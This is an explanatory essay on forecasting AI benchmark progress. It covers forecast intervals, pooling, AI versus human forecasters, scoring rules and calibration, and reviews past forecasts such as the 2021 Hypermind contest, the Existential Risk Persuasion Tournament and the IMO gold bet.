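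A 10% chance that a successful agent gets no qualifying score in time reduces the probability from 61% to 55%. This result is quite sensitive to the assumed pace. It would be 36% with a median pace of 0.15 a month and 69% with 0.25. The final forecast is a **55%** chance that the best score is 80% or more, with a median of about 82% and a 90% interval from 50% to 95%.

### How wide the interval should be

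The calculation alone gives a 90% interval of about 61% to 93%. The forecast's interval is wider because the calculation assumes that the list of ceilings is complete and that the recent trend is relevant. The calculation also leaves out the chance that slow testing puts the published record well behind what agents can do.

People usually make their ranges too narrow. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) discusses the 90% intervals that readers gave for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers could have given 0 to 100%, which was certain to contain the answer, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain it, whatever it turned out to be.

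Carlini could show that the forecasters were overconfident years before the answers were known. Suppose five people give 90% confidence intervals of 40–60%, 55–70%, 65–80%, 75–90% and 85–99%. No score falls inside more than two of them, so at least three people will be wrong. A well-calibrated group could be unlucky on a single question, but Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. If at most half the intervals on each question can contain the answer, then 90% of them can't contain it overall.

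The errors of similar past forecasts are a better starting point for the interval's width. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted record scores from release dates, their typical error was between 8.2 and 12.5 points, depending on the method. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 times the typical error on each side, or between 13 and 21 points. An interval of 5 points either side of a forecast for next year's record score would therefore need a very good explanation, unless the score is already close to its ceiling.

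Forecasters can use their own past errors to correct the width of their intervals. They divide each error by the standard deviation they stated at the time, square the results, average them and take the square root. If four errors were 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 times the stated standard deviation, the result is about 1.6, and future intervals should be 1.6 times as wide. Four forecasts are too few to be confident in that factor, but they are better than nothing.

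The forecast range also has to widen with time. If the monthly pace is constant but uncertain by 0.08, the log-odds are uncertain by 0.24 after three months and by 1.1 by the end of 2027. People who use the same "plus or minus 10 points" for both dates are probably too unsure about the earlier one or, more often, too sure about the later one.

Finally, the interval has to be consistent with the yes-or-no forecast. If the chance of reaching 80% is 55%, the median must be at least 80%, so it could be 82% but not 70%.

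### Pooling several people's forecasts

Pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts they combine. Forecasters commonly pool probabilities by taking the median, or by averaging the log-odds and converting the result back into a probability.

Suppose five people give the RLI question 20%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 95%. The median is 50%. Their log-odds are −1.39, −0.62, 0, 0.41 and 2.94, which average 0.27, equivalent to a probability of 57%. The gap between the median and this average becomes much larger if the most confident person says 99.9% instead.

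| Highest forecast | Ordinary mean | Median | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 53% | 50% | 74% |

Averaging log-odds gives great weight to near-certain forecasts. This helps if the forecaster has seen an unpublished result, but does harm if they are careless or like to sound sure. The median is safer for a large group of strangers. For a small group with good records and different information, mean log-odds makes better use of what its members know, especially with a cap on extreme forecasts. A cap of 98% lowers the 74% in the table to 61%.

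Pooling forecasters' inputs can give a different answer from pooling their final forecasts. For example, suppose three people estimate the chance that a team will try a benchmark and the chance that it will succeed if it tries. The first gives 20% and 90%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 90% and 20%, so their final forecasts are 18%, 25% and 18%. The median final forecast is 18%, but multiplying the median inputs gives 25%. Pooling the final forecasts is generally better, because each person's inputs were meant to go together.

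Intervals need more care, because taking the median of each end can hide disagreement. In the programming-contest example, the five intervals have a median lower end of 65% and a median upper end of 80%. The pooled interval is as narrow as one person's, even though the five together span 40% to 99%. Treating each person's distribution as an equally likely scenario gives roughly 46% to 95%, which preserves the disagreement.

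### What AI forecasters add

AI systems can now supply some of the forecasts in the pool. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, generalist forecasters with top records in past tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses language models to search for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

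A test of whether Cassi was exactly as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy or a small lead for either side. The comparison is also indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions.

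Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects further objections, including that the organisers test so many AI systems that one might pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the point is fair. In *Not So Fast*, the company also asks whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. If an AI forecast copies a market's price, pooling the two counts the same opinion twice.

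More direct comparisons also show a small gap between human and AI forecasters. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head score, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the first quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 17.7 points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest of about fifty questions in which people took the top two places and an AI system came third.

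Most of these questions are about subjects like elections, wars and prices, so good results on them may not carry over to benchmarks. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, calls AI progress an anomaly because both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating it. For example, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and it solved one. Alexander suggests that the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly may work badly in this field. He also reports a less worrying explanation from some experts: progress in different areas of AI is correlated, so what look like many separate mistakes may be closer to one.

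AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, which many benchmark forecasts depend on. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about mid-2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions. They also said that telling a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't help much, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

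AI systems are still useful here because they can answer hundreds of related questions cheaply, and the forecaster can check the answers against each other. Suppose a system gives an agent a 40% chance of reaching 80% on the RLI. Asked separately, it gives a 30% chance of a new training method, a 60% chance of success with one and a 45% chance without one. Those answers imply an overall chance of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.45, or about 50%. The 40% is inconsistent with them because it is lower than the chance of success in either scenario.

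## Scoring a forecast once the result is known

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a number. Forecasters use one to compare themselves with others and to find out whether they are too confident. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

### Scores for yes-or-no forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

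Brier score = (p − o)².

A 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the score of an uninformed forecaster. Published scores are not always on the same scale, because some tournaments use a version that is twice as large, as the statistician David Aldous notes. On that scale, always saying 50% scores 0.5.

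The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster thought very unlikely. In the earlier ARC-AGI-3 example, the trend alone gave the November result about a 1 in 20,000 chance, and the mixture gave it about 6%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 1.00 for the trend and 0.88 for the mixture, but their logarithmic scores are 9.9 and 2.8. The logarithmic score therefore seems better for benchmarks where sudden jumps matter, though a single careless forecast of 0% can make a forecaster's average infinite if the event happens.

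*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that two good scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however many questions there are. People comparing forecasters should therefore choose the rule before the results come in.

### Why exaggerating doesn't help

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating anything other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if stating anything else makes their expected score worse. The table shows the score a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance should expect from stating different probabilities.

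| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the first two rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The last column uses the plain difference between probability and outcome, which isn't a proper rule because forecasters get the best expected score by claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a similar rule for distributions encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the outcomes they think most likely.

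The Brier score works because of a piece of algebra that Aldous uses to study tournaments. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, which comes from chance. The second is zero only if q = p. In the example, stating 90% instead of 70% adds 0.2², or 0.04.

Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is less useful. A forecast of 51% earns the same credit as one of 99%, so forecasters have no reason to work out which is closer to the truth.

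### Scores for distributions

When a forecast is a distribution, the simplest check is the outcome's percentile, which is the share of the distribution below the actual result. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. The distributions are too narrow if the percentiles bunch at both ends and too wide if they bunch in the middle. If most percentiles are above 50, the forecasts are too low.

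Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. It should be close to 90% for 90% intervals, but it varies a lot in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten such intervals, there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the result.

Forecasters can also get good coverage by giving intervals so wide that they are useless. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as making distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated. Their interval score penalizes both width and misses. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval.

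The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and the term in square brackets is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula treats every possible threshold as a yes-or-no question, takes the Brier score for each and adds them up. For benchmark scores, CRPS is in percentage points. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is the absolute error.

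Suppose three people all predict a median of 50% with a bell curve, and the record turns out to be 60%.

| Standard deviation | 90% interval | Percentile of outcome | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 42–58% | 98th | 52 | 7.3 |
| 15 points | 25–75% | 75th | 49 | 6.1 |
| 25 points | 9–91% | 66th | 82 | 7.4 |

Someone who predicted exactly 50% with no range would have a CRPS of 10. Coverage alone can't distinguish between the last two forecasts in the table, because both intervals contain 60%. The middle forecast has the best CRPS, and the narrow and very wide forecasts score about the same.

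Distributions can also be scored with a logarithmic score, but it has a weakness on benchmarks. It depends only on the height of the forecast curve at the exact result, so a forecaster gets no credit for putting high probability just beside it. A test with 100 equally weighted problems has only 101 possible results, and a forecaster could improve their logarithmic score by placing a tall, thin spike on each one. CRPS avoids this problem, which came up in a 2005 forecasting challenge, according to Gneiting and Raftery.

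### Scoring Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt's 60% and 30% forecasts can't be scored because nobody ran his scaffold on a newer model with good vision. The scores for the other three forecasts depend on how the reader treats a fine-tuning team that never existed and the success of o3, which was a different model.

| Reading | 70% forecast | 35% forecast | 80% forecast | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
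|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 counts for both team forecasts | true | true | true | 0.184 | 0.54 |
| o3 counts for beating crowd workers only | true | false | true | 0.084 | 0.34 |
| A team that never started counts as failing | false | false | true | 0.218 | 0.62 |
| The team's condition was never met | void | void | true | 0.040 | 0.22 |

In the top row, the Brier scores are 0.09, 0.4225 and 0.04, which average 0.184. If the event given 35% is instead judged not to have happened, its score falls to 0.1225 and the average to 0.084. Most revisions to the probabilities would have changed the average less. If Greenblatt had given all three events ten percentage points more, the top-row average would have been 0.118. To reach 0.084 by changing only the 35% forecast, he would have needed to raise it to 65%.

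The void reading gives him the lowest penalty because it leaves only one question, on which he was confident and right, so the lower penalty doesn't mean he forecast better. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of questions. A 35% forecast receives a penalty of at least 0.1225 even if 35% is the right probability, so uncertain questions raise any forecaster's average.

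To allow for this, we can use a method from *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* and compare the actual Brier score with the score the forecaster should expect if their probabilities are right. This expected score is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.199 for Greenblatt's three forecasts. The third reading gives a slightly worse score than that, and the other three give better ones. But luck alone would typically move an average of three such scores by about 0.1, so none of the readings is strong evidence that his probabilities were too high or too low.

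A common alternative is a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast. The reference could be a constant 50% or, more usefully for benchmarks, the probability implied by a simple trend line. Greenblatt's improvement over a constant 50% is 26% on the first reading and 66% on the second. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores generally aren't proper, although for the Brier version the benefit of misstating a probability becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

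### How many forecasts show calibration?

Five forecasts can barely distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one who is 10 points off. Suppose someone gives five independent events a 70% chance each. The most likely result is that three or four of them happen, with a probability of 67% if the true chance is 70% and 60% if the true chance is 60%.

To detect the difference reliably, a tester might accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster and want an 80% chance of catching the miscalibrated one. The number of forecasts needed is about

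((1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 170.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting a real error. Forecasts nearer to certainty are easier to check because chance affects their results less. If the forecaster says 90% and the true rate is 80%, about 86 forecasts are enough to detect the error.

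Comparing two forecasters takes even more questions. If events really happen 60% of the time, then by Aldous's formula a forecaster who always says 70% has a Brier score only 0.01 worse per question, on average, than one who always says 60%. On a single question, chance moves the difference between their scores by about 0.1. Showing that the second forecaster is better therefore takes about 750 questions, with the same error rates as before. This is more than the calibration test needs because the two forecasters tie if 65% of the events happen, so a chance deviation of only five percentage points hides the difference.

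*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, from the Metaculus Journal, reached a similar conclusion by simulating 1,000 tournaments. One forecaster knew the true probabilities, and the others gave those probabilities with random errors added. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests.

In the discussion of the simulation, one reader was told that being consistently 10 points off matters, even though standard tests struggle to detect a difference that small after 100 questions. That seems right, because a sponsor who will pay for a $10 million attempt only if it has at least a 65% chance of success would fund it at a forecast of 70% but not at 60%.

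### Forecasts that share a cause

These sample sizes assume that the questions are independent, but questions about benchmarks often aren't. Suppose a new training method has a 40% chance of appearing this year. With it, the score on each of 20 benchmarks has an 80% chance of passing some threshold, and without it, a 20% chance. The correct forecast for every benchmark is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%.

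A forecaster who gives each of the 20 thresholds a 44% chance of being passed is perfectly calibrated, but will usually see about 16 passed or about four, and almost never the nine that someone checking their calibration would expect. Either way, one event makes the forecaster look badly wrong.

If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n questions provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

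independent ones. In this example ρ is 0.35, so the 20 questions count as 2.6. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, since even a thousand would count as fewer than three. If the questions instead came in groups of five, with a separate cause for each group, a tester would need about 410 to match 170 independent ones.

Reasoning models were a shared cause of this kind. A forecaster who left them out in mid-2024 would have been too low on mathematics, coding and puzzles at once, while a single correct guess about them could have passed for skill on dozens of questions. Greenblatt's three forecasts also amount to fewer than three independent tests, because most of the evidence on them comes from o3 and a team that reached 85% would automatically have beaten the crowd workers.

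Asking about several dates causes the same problem. For some questions, ForecastBench asks for up to eight forecasts that differ only in the date. These help compare short-term with long-term accuracy, but they aren't eight independent tests. Forecasters can learn more about their calibration by spreading questions over several years and subjects, then checking whether they made the same mistake in each year.

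### Scoring by pace

Some forecasts describe a path instead of giving probabilities. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with predicted values for benchmarks, revenue and computing. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared how fast each measure had moved with how fast the scenario expected it to move. A simple version of the calculation is

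pace = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value).

For example, in the scenario the SWE-bench Verified record rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The actual record was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. The pace is 2.5/13, or 0.19, so progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted.

Pace is easy to understand and helps update later predictions. If progress stays at 65% of the predicted pace, an event expected after 24 months should happen after about 37.

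The result depends heavily on the starting value. If the SWE-bench record had started at 70%, a difference of ten problems out of 500, the pace would have been 0.30. Research uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, had a pace of just 17%. One of the scenario's writers explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this came mostly from revising the starting estimate.

As an invented example, suppose forecasters think AI makes research 1.3 times as fast today and predict 1.6 times in a year. They later decide that the speed-up was 1.1 at the start and 1.35 at the end. The gain is then 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 (17%) if measured from the old starting value, but 0.25 (83%) if measured from the new one. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in replies to readers that its method arguably made the grade too harsh.

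The pace also depends on the scale used to measure change. If a forecaster expects revenue to grow eightfold and it grows fourfold, the pace is 3/7, or 43%, in dollars, but two out of three, or 67%, in doublings. The pace can also be enormous for a measure that the forecaster expected to stay almost flat, because the actual change is divided by a predicted change close to zero.

An average pace can hide errors that cancel out. One published figure combined OpenAI's revenue, which grew faster than predicted, with its valuation, which grew more slowly than predicted. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing, and Lifland and Kokotajlo got an overall pace of about 65% when they averaged by category but 75% when they averaged the predictions individually. They preferred the lower figure because they thought computing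 was less informative about AI capabilities.

Pace also leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Two people could both predict 85% on SWE-bench Verified, while one gave a 1% chance to a result below 75% and the other gave it a 30% chance. If the result was below 75%, they would get the same pace, although the second made a much better forecast.

### Grading your own forecasts

Forecasters who grade themselves can raise their scores after the fact, for example by giving partial credit. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half. For the predictions made in 2025, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses, counting partial hits as half raises the score from 20% to 45%.

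The State of AI Report tells readers to be suspicious of its partial grades and gives a reason for each one. It also enforces its deadlines strictly. Its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model still counts as a miss because it came true too late. However, the predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. A 48% hit rate would show excellent calibration if the writers had given each event a 50% chance, but poor calibration if they had given each a 90% chance.

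Dropping questions is harder for readers to notice. A forecaster can legitimately void a conditional forecast if its condition was never met, but may be more willing to void the ones that went badly. In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues prevent selective dropping by filling in missing answers. If a system skips a question, they enter the prediction market's forecast, or 50% if there isn't one.

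Graders can have good reasons to drop a prediction. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded *AI 2027* again and left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 because they were old. That makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the omitted predictions included the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been far behind the forecast. The update listed what it had removed, but publishing the grade both with and without the old predictions would have been even better.

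The last common fault is choosing the criteria after seeing the result. The same update raises the possibility that its worst miss, on how much the public cared about AI, came from a badly chosen survey question. That may well be right, but people rarely look for a better measure after a success. Greenblatt faced a similar choice when he graded his 80% forecast. He said it was clearly true if o3 counted as a next-generation multimodal model, and that he didn't know how to count o1.

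A grader who has to postpone a verdict can still commit to a test for it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review of a 2024 essay about AI progress, leaves some predictions open and states what evidence would change each verdict. If a prediction's result is already in but disputed, the forecaster can ask someone else to grade it, or publish the score under every reasonable reading.

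## Checking the record: forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

The 12.7% forecast for MATH, which Minerva beat by almost 38 points, came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned in August 2021. That contest and a larger tournament in 2022 are good early tests of benchmark forecasting because the forecasters gave probabilities in advance and had some money at stake.

### The Hypermind contest

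Steinhardt's group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to the accuracy of their forecasts. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the record on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests video recognition. The fourth tests robustness by measuring the share of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it.

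| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, so the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The error on MATH is harder to excuse because it was so large. The record was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected its log-odds to rise by 0.67. The log-odds rose by 2.61, almost four times as much.

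Robustness was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly. But the shortfall was less than 4 points on a single benchmark, which is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

The forecasters were unlucky that Minerva came out on the closing day, but their forecasts for later years were also much too low.

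| Date | MATH forecast made in 2021 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last figure is the record from Barnett's Metaculus question, which closed six months before the contest's final date. In 2021, Steinhardt thought the 52% forecast was surprisingly high. He wrote that 80% by 2028 would be consistent with the forecasters' trend, which seemed "just wild" to him.

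### Did the interface force narrow intervals?

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, so some forecasters may have looked more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, a contestant, complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He estimated a 40% chance that, without it, the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's too.

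The limit doesn't explain why Lifland's MATH forecast was too low, because he hadn't used all the width available to him there. He would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They forecast the MATH record for 2026 using Elicit, a tool that let them draw any distribution they liked. Minerva's 50.3% was at about their 75th percentile, so they had given roughly a one in four chance to a higher score by 2026. Minerva reached 50.3% about four years before then.

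Samotsvety's forecast also weakens the argument that Hypermind's forecasters were too pessimistic because the contest paid too little. Hypermind's prizes came to about $20 per person per question, but Samotsvety's members earned a high hourly rate and were still too pessimistic. However, Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may not be independent evidence.

Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the contestants. He had expected less progress than the contestants did, and he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. He also cited at least one person who had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He may have been right, but those researchers hadn't written down forecasts that anyone could check.

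### The second year

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in July 2022, using the list of possible improvements described earlier. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% was at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU.

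The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts at the time but expected a little more progress, and Steinhardt judged its forecasts slightly better than his own. By the time the MATH question closed, the crowd had become too optimistic. The final median on Metaculus was 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%, and the result was just below that range.

Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August 2022, a month longer than Steinhardt, and could have read his reasoning. They did better than him on MATH, because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result. On MMLU the result was far outside their distribution. Their median in July had been 72.5%. Developers could probably have beaten that by combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, which Steinhardt calculated would give a score of 74.2%.

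Steinhardt also wanted to compare AI experts with superforecasters. Both groups had made forecasts in a 2022 tournament, but only for 2024 and 2030, so he couldn't score them yet. Instead, he calculated the chance that Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024 gave to a score above each group's 95th percentile. If Metaculus was right and the groups were well calibrated, that chance would usually be about 5%.

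| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |
| AI experts | about 15% | about 30% |
| Superforecasters | about 25% | about 50% |

He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters and then Hypermind. The experts' place surprised him, because a year earlier he had thought experts underestimated progress more than generalists did. He suggested that the experts who entered tournaments might be better than average, and that people think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark.

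The top of the ranking is based on two questions, as Steinhardt acknowledged, and GPT-4 set the record on both. A forecaster whose range was far too wide would also see results fall near the middle of the distribution. Steinhardt's reasoning is better evidence of skill than the percentiles are, because most of the improvements he listed happened.

Metaculus's wider record on AI is less impressive. Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder, published an analysis of the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, out of 111 AI questions it had commissioned from the site. The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions with numerical answers (higher is better). About 70% of the crowd's forecasts scored better than a flat distribution over the permitted range.

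Later writing sometimes reports only the first year's results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. Steinhardt described the Hypermind forecasts for 2022 that way, but he thought the experts had done fairly well for 2023.

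### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt couldn't yet score the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views on the long-term threats.

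By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension benchmark with long passages.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
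| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. If so, the experts' figures aren't bad. The MATH result was at about the 79th percentile of their forecast, and a calibrated forecaster should see results at or above that percentile about one time in five.

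The superforecasters did worse than the experts. If the three benchmarks were independent, a calibrated group would have all three results in the top 20.1% of its distributions less than 1% of the time. The corresponding probability for the experts is about 8%. Neither figure should be taken literally, because better language models raised all three scores and the benchmarks were therefore not independent. Still, the results support Steinhardt's ranking of the two groups. They also suggest that his substitute was somewhat harsh, because the MATH and MMLU results seem to have stayed below the superforecasters' 95th percentiles.

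Across all resolved questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The AI questions were a small part of the total, and the experts did relatively worse on the others.

| Climate question, 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
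|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This helped their accuracy on AI, where change was fast, and hurt it on climate technology, where change was slow. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or specialists may expect more progress in their own field. We can't tell which from four AI questions whose results had a common cause.

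Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose ten independent events each have a true probability of 3%. Always predicting 0% gives a slightly worse expected Brier score than predicting 3%. But there is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, in which case predicting 0% gets a perfect score and predicting 3% does not.

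A no-change rule would do terribly on a benchmark like MATH, so its success in the tournament is no reason to use it for AI scores. But that success does help explain the superforecasters' mistakes. Expecting little change works well on most questions in such a tournament, and people with excellent general records have probably learned to do it.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. The pooled forecasts didn't beat the trend rule. They may have beaten the no-change rule, but the evidence is weak. Hypermind's 12.7% was already a pooled forecast, and pooling removes errors that differ from person to person but can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

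### Olympiad gold by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems over two days. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results. OpenAI said its model had two sessions of four and a half hours each, had no tools or internet, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

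In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, the AI risk writer Paul Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes on AI risk, gave more than 16%. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. The two disagreed more broadly about whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden, and this was one of the few questions they could find that would resolve soon enough to test their views.

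The table scores them and the tournament groups with the logarithmic penalty from the previous section, treating 8% and 16% as exact. It also includes a play-money Manifold market on the same subject, at the price one trader had pushed it to soon after it opened.

| Forecaster | Probability | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 3.77 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.53 |
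| Tournament domain experts | 8.6% | 2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.83 |
| Manifold market, early 2022 | 40% | 0.92 |

The market had been at 58% until that trader, who thought 40% was still far too high, bet against it. A new market with few traders is a poor guide to informed opinion, so its accuracy may just have been luck. The tournament forecasts were made months after the others, when many of the forecasters could have known about Minerva.

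Christiano had agreed beforehand that Yudkowsky would gain "1 bit of epistemic credit" if AI won gold. That is log₂(16/8), because Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. He would have gained less because both thought failure was likely, so it would have been little evidence for either view. AI did win gold, but one bit only doubles the odds that an observer should give Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, and Christiano noted that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

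He also said he would change his mind less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the new models failed on the one "brutal" problem, and that earlier systems had already come close to solving problems as hard as the others. Anyone following those systems in spring 2025 should have thought gold far more likely than people did in 2022.

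### Why were the forecasts too low?

In the Open Philanthropy questions, the Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Its forecasts showed no sign of bias in either direction over all 69 questions. This pattern suggests that the crowd had trouble mainly with benchmarks, rather than a general tendency to underrate AI. However, some of the other measures are poor guides to AI progress, since many supercomputers run physics simulations and have little to do with AI.

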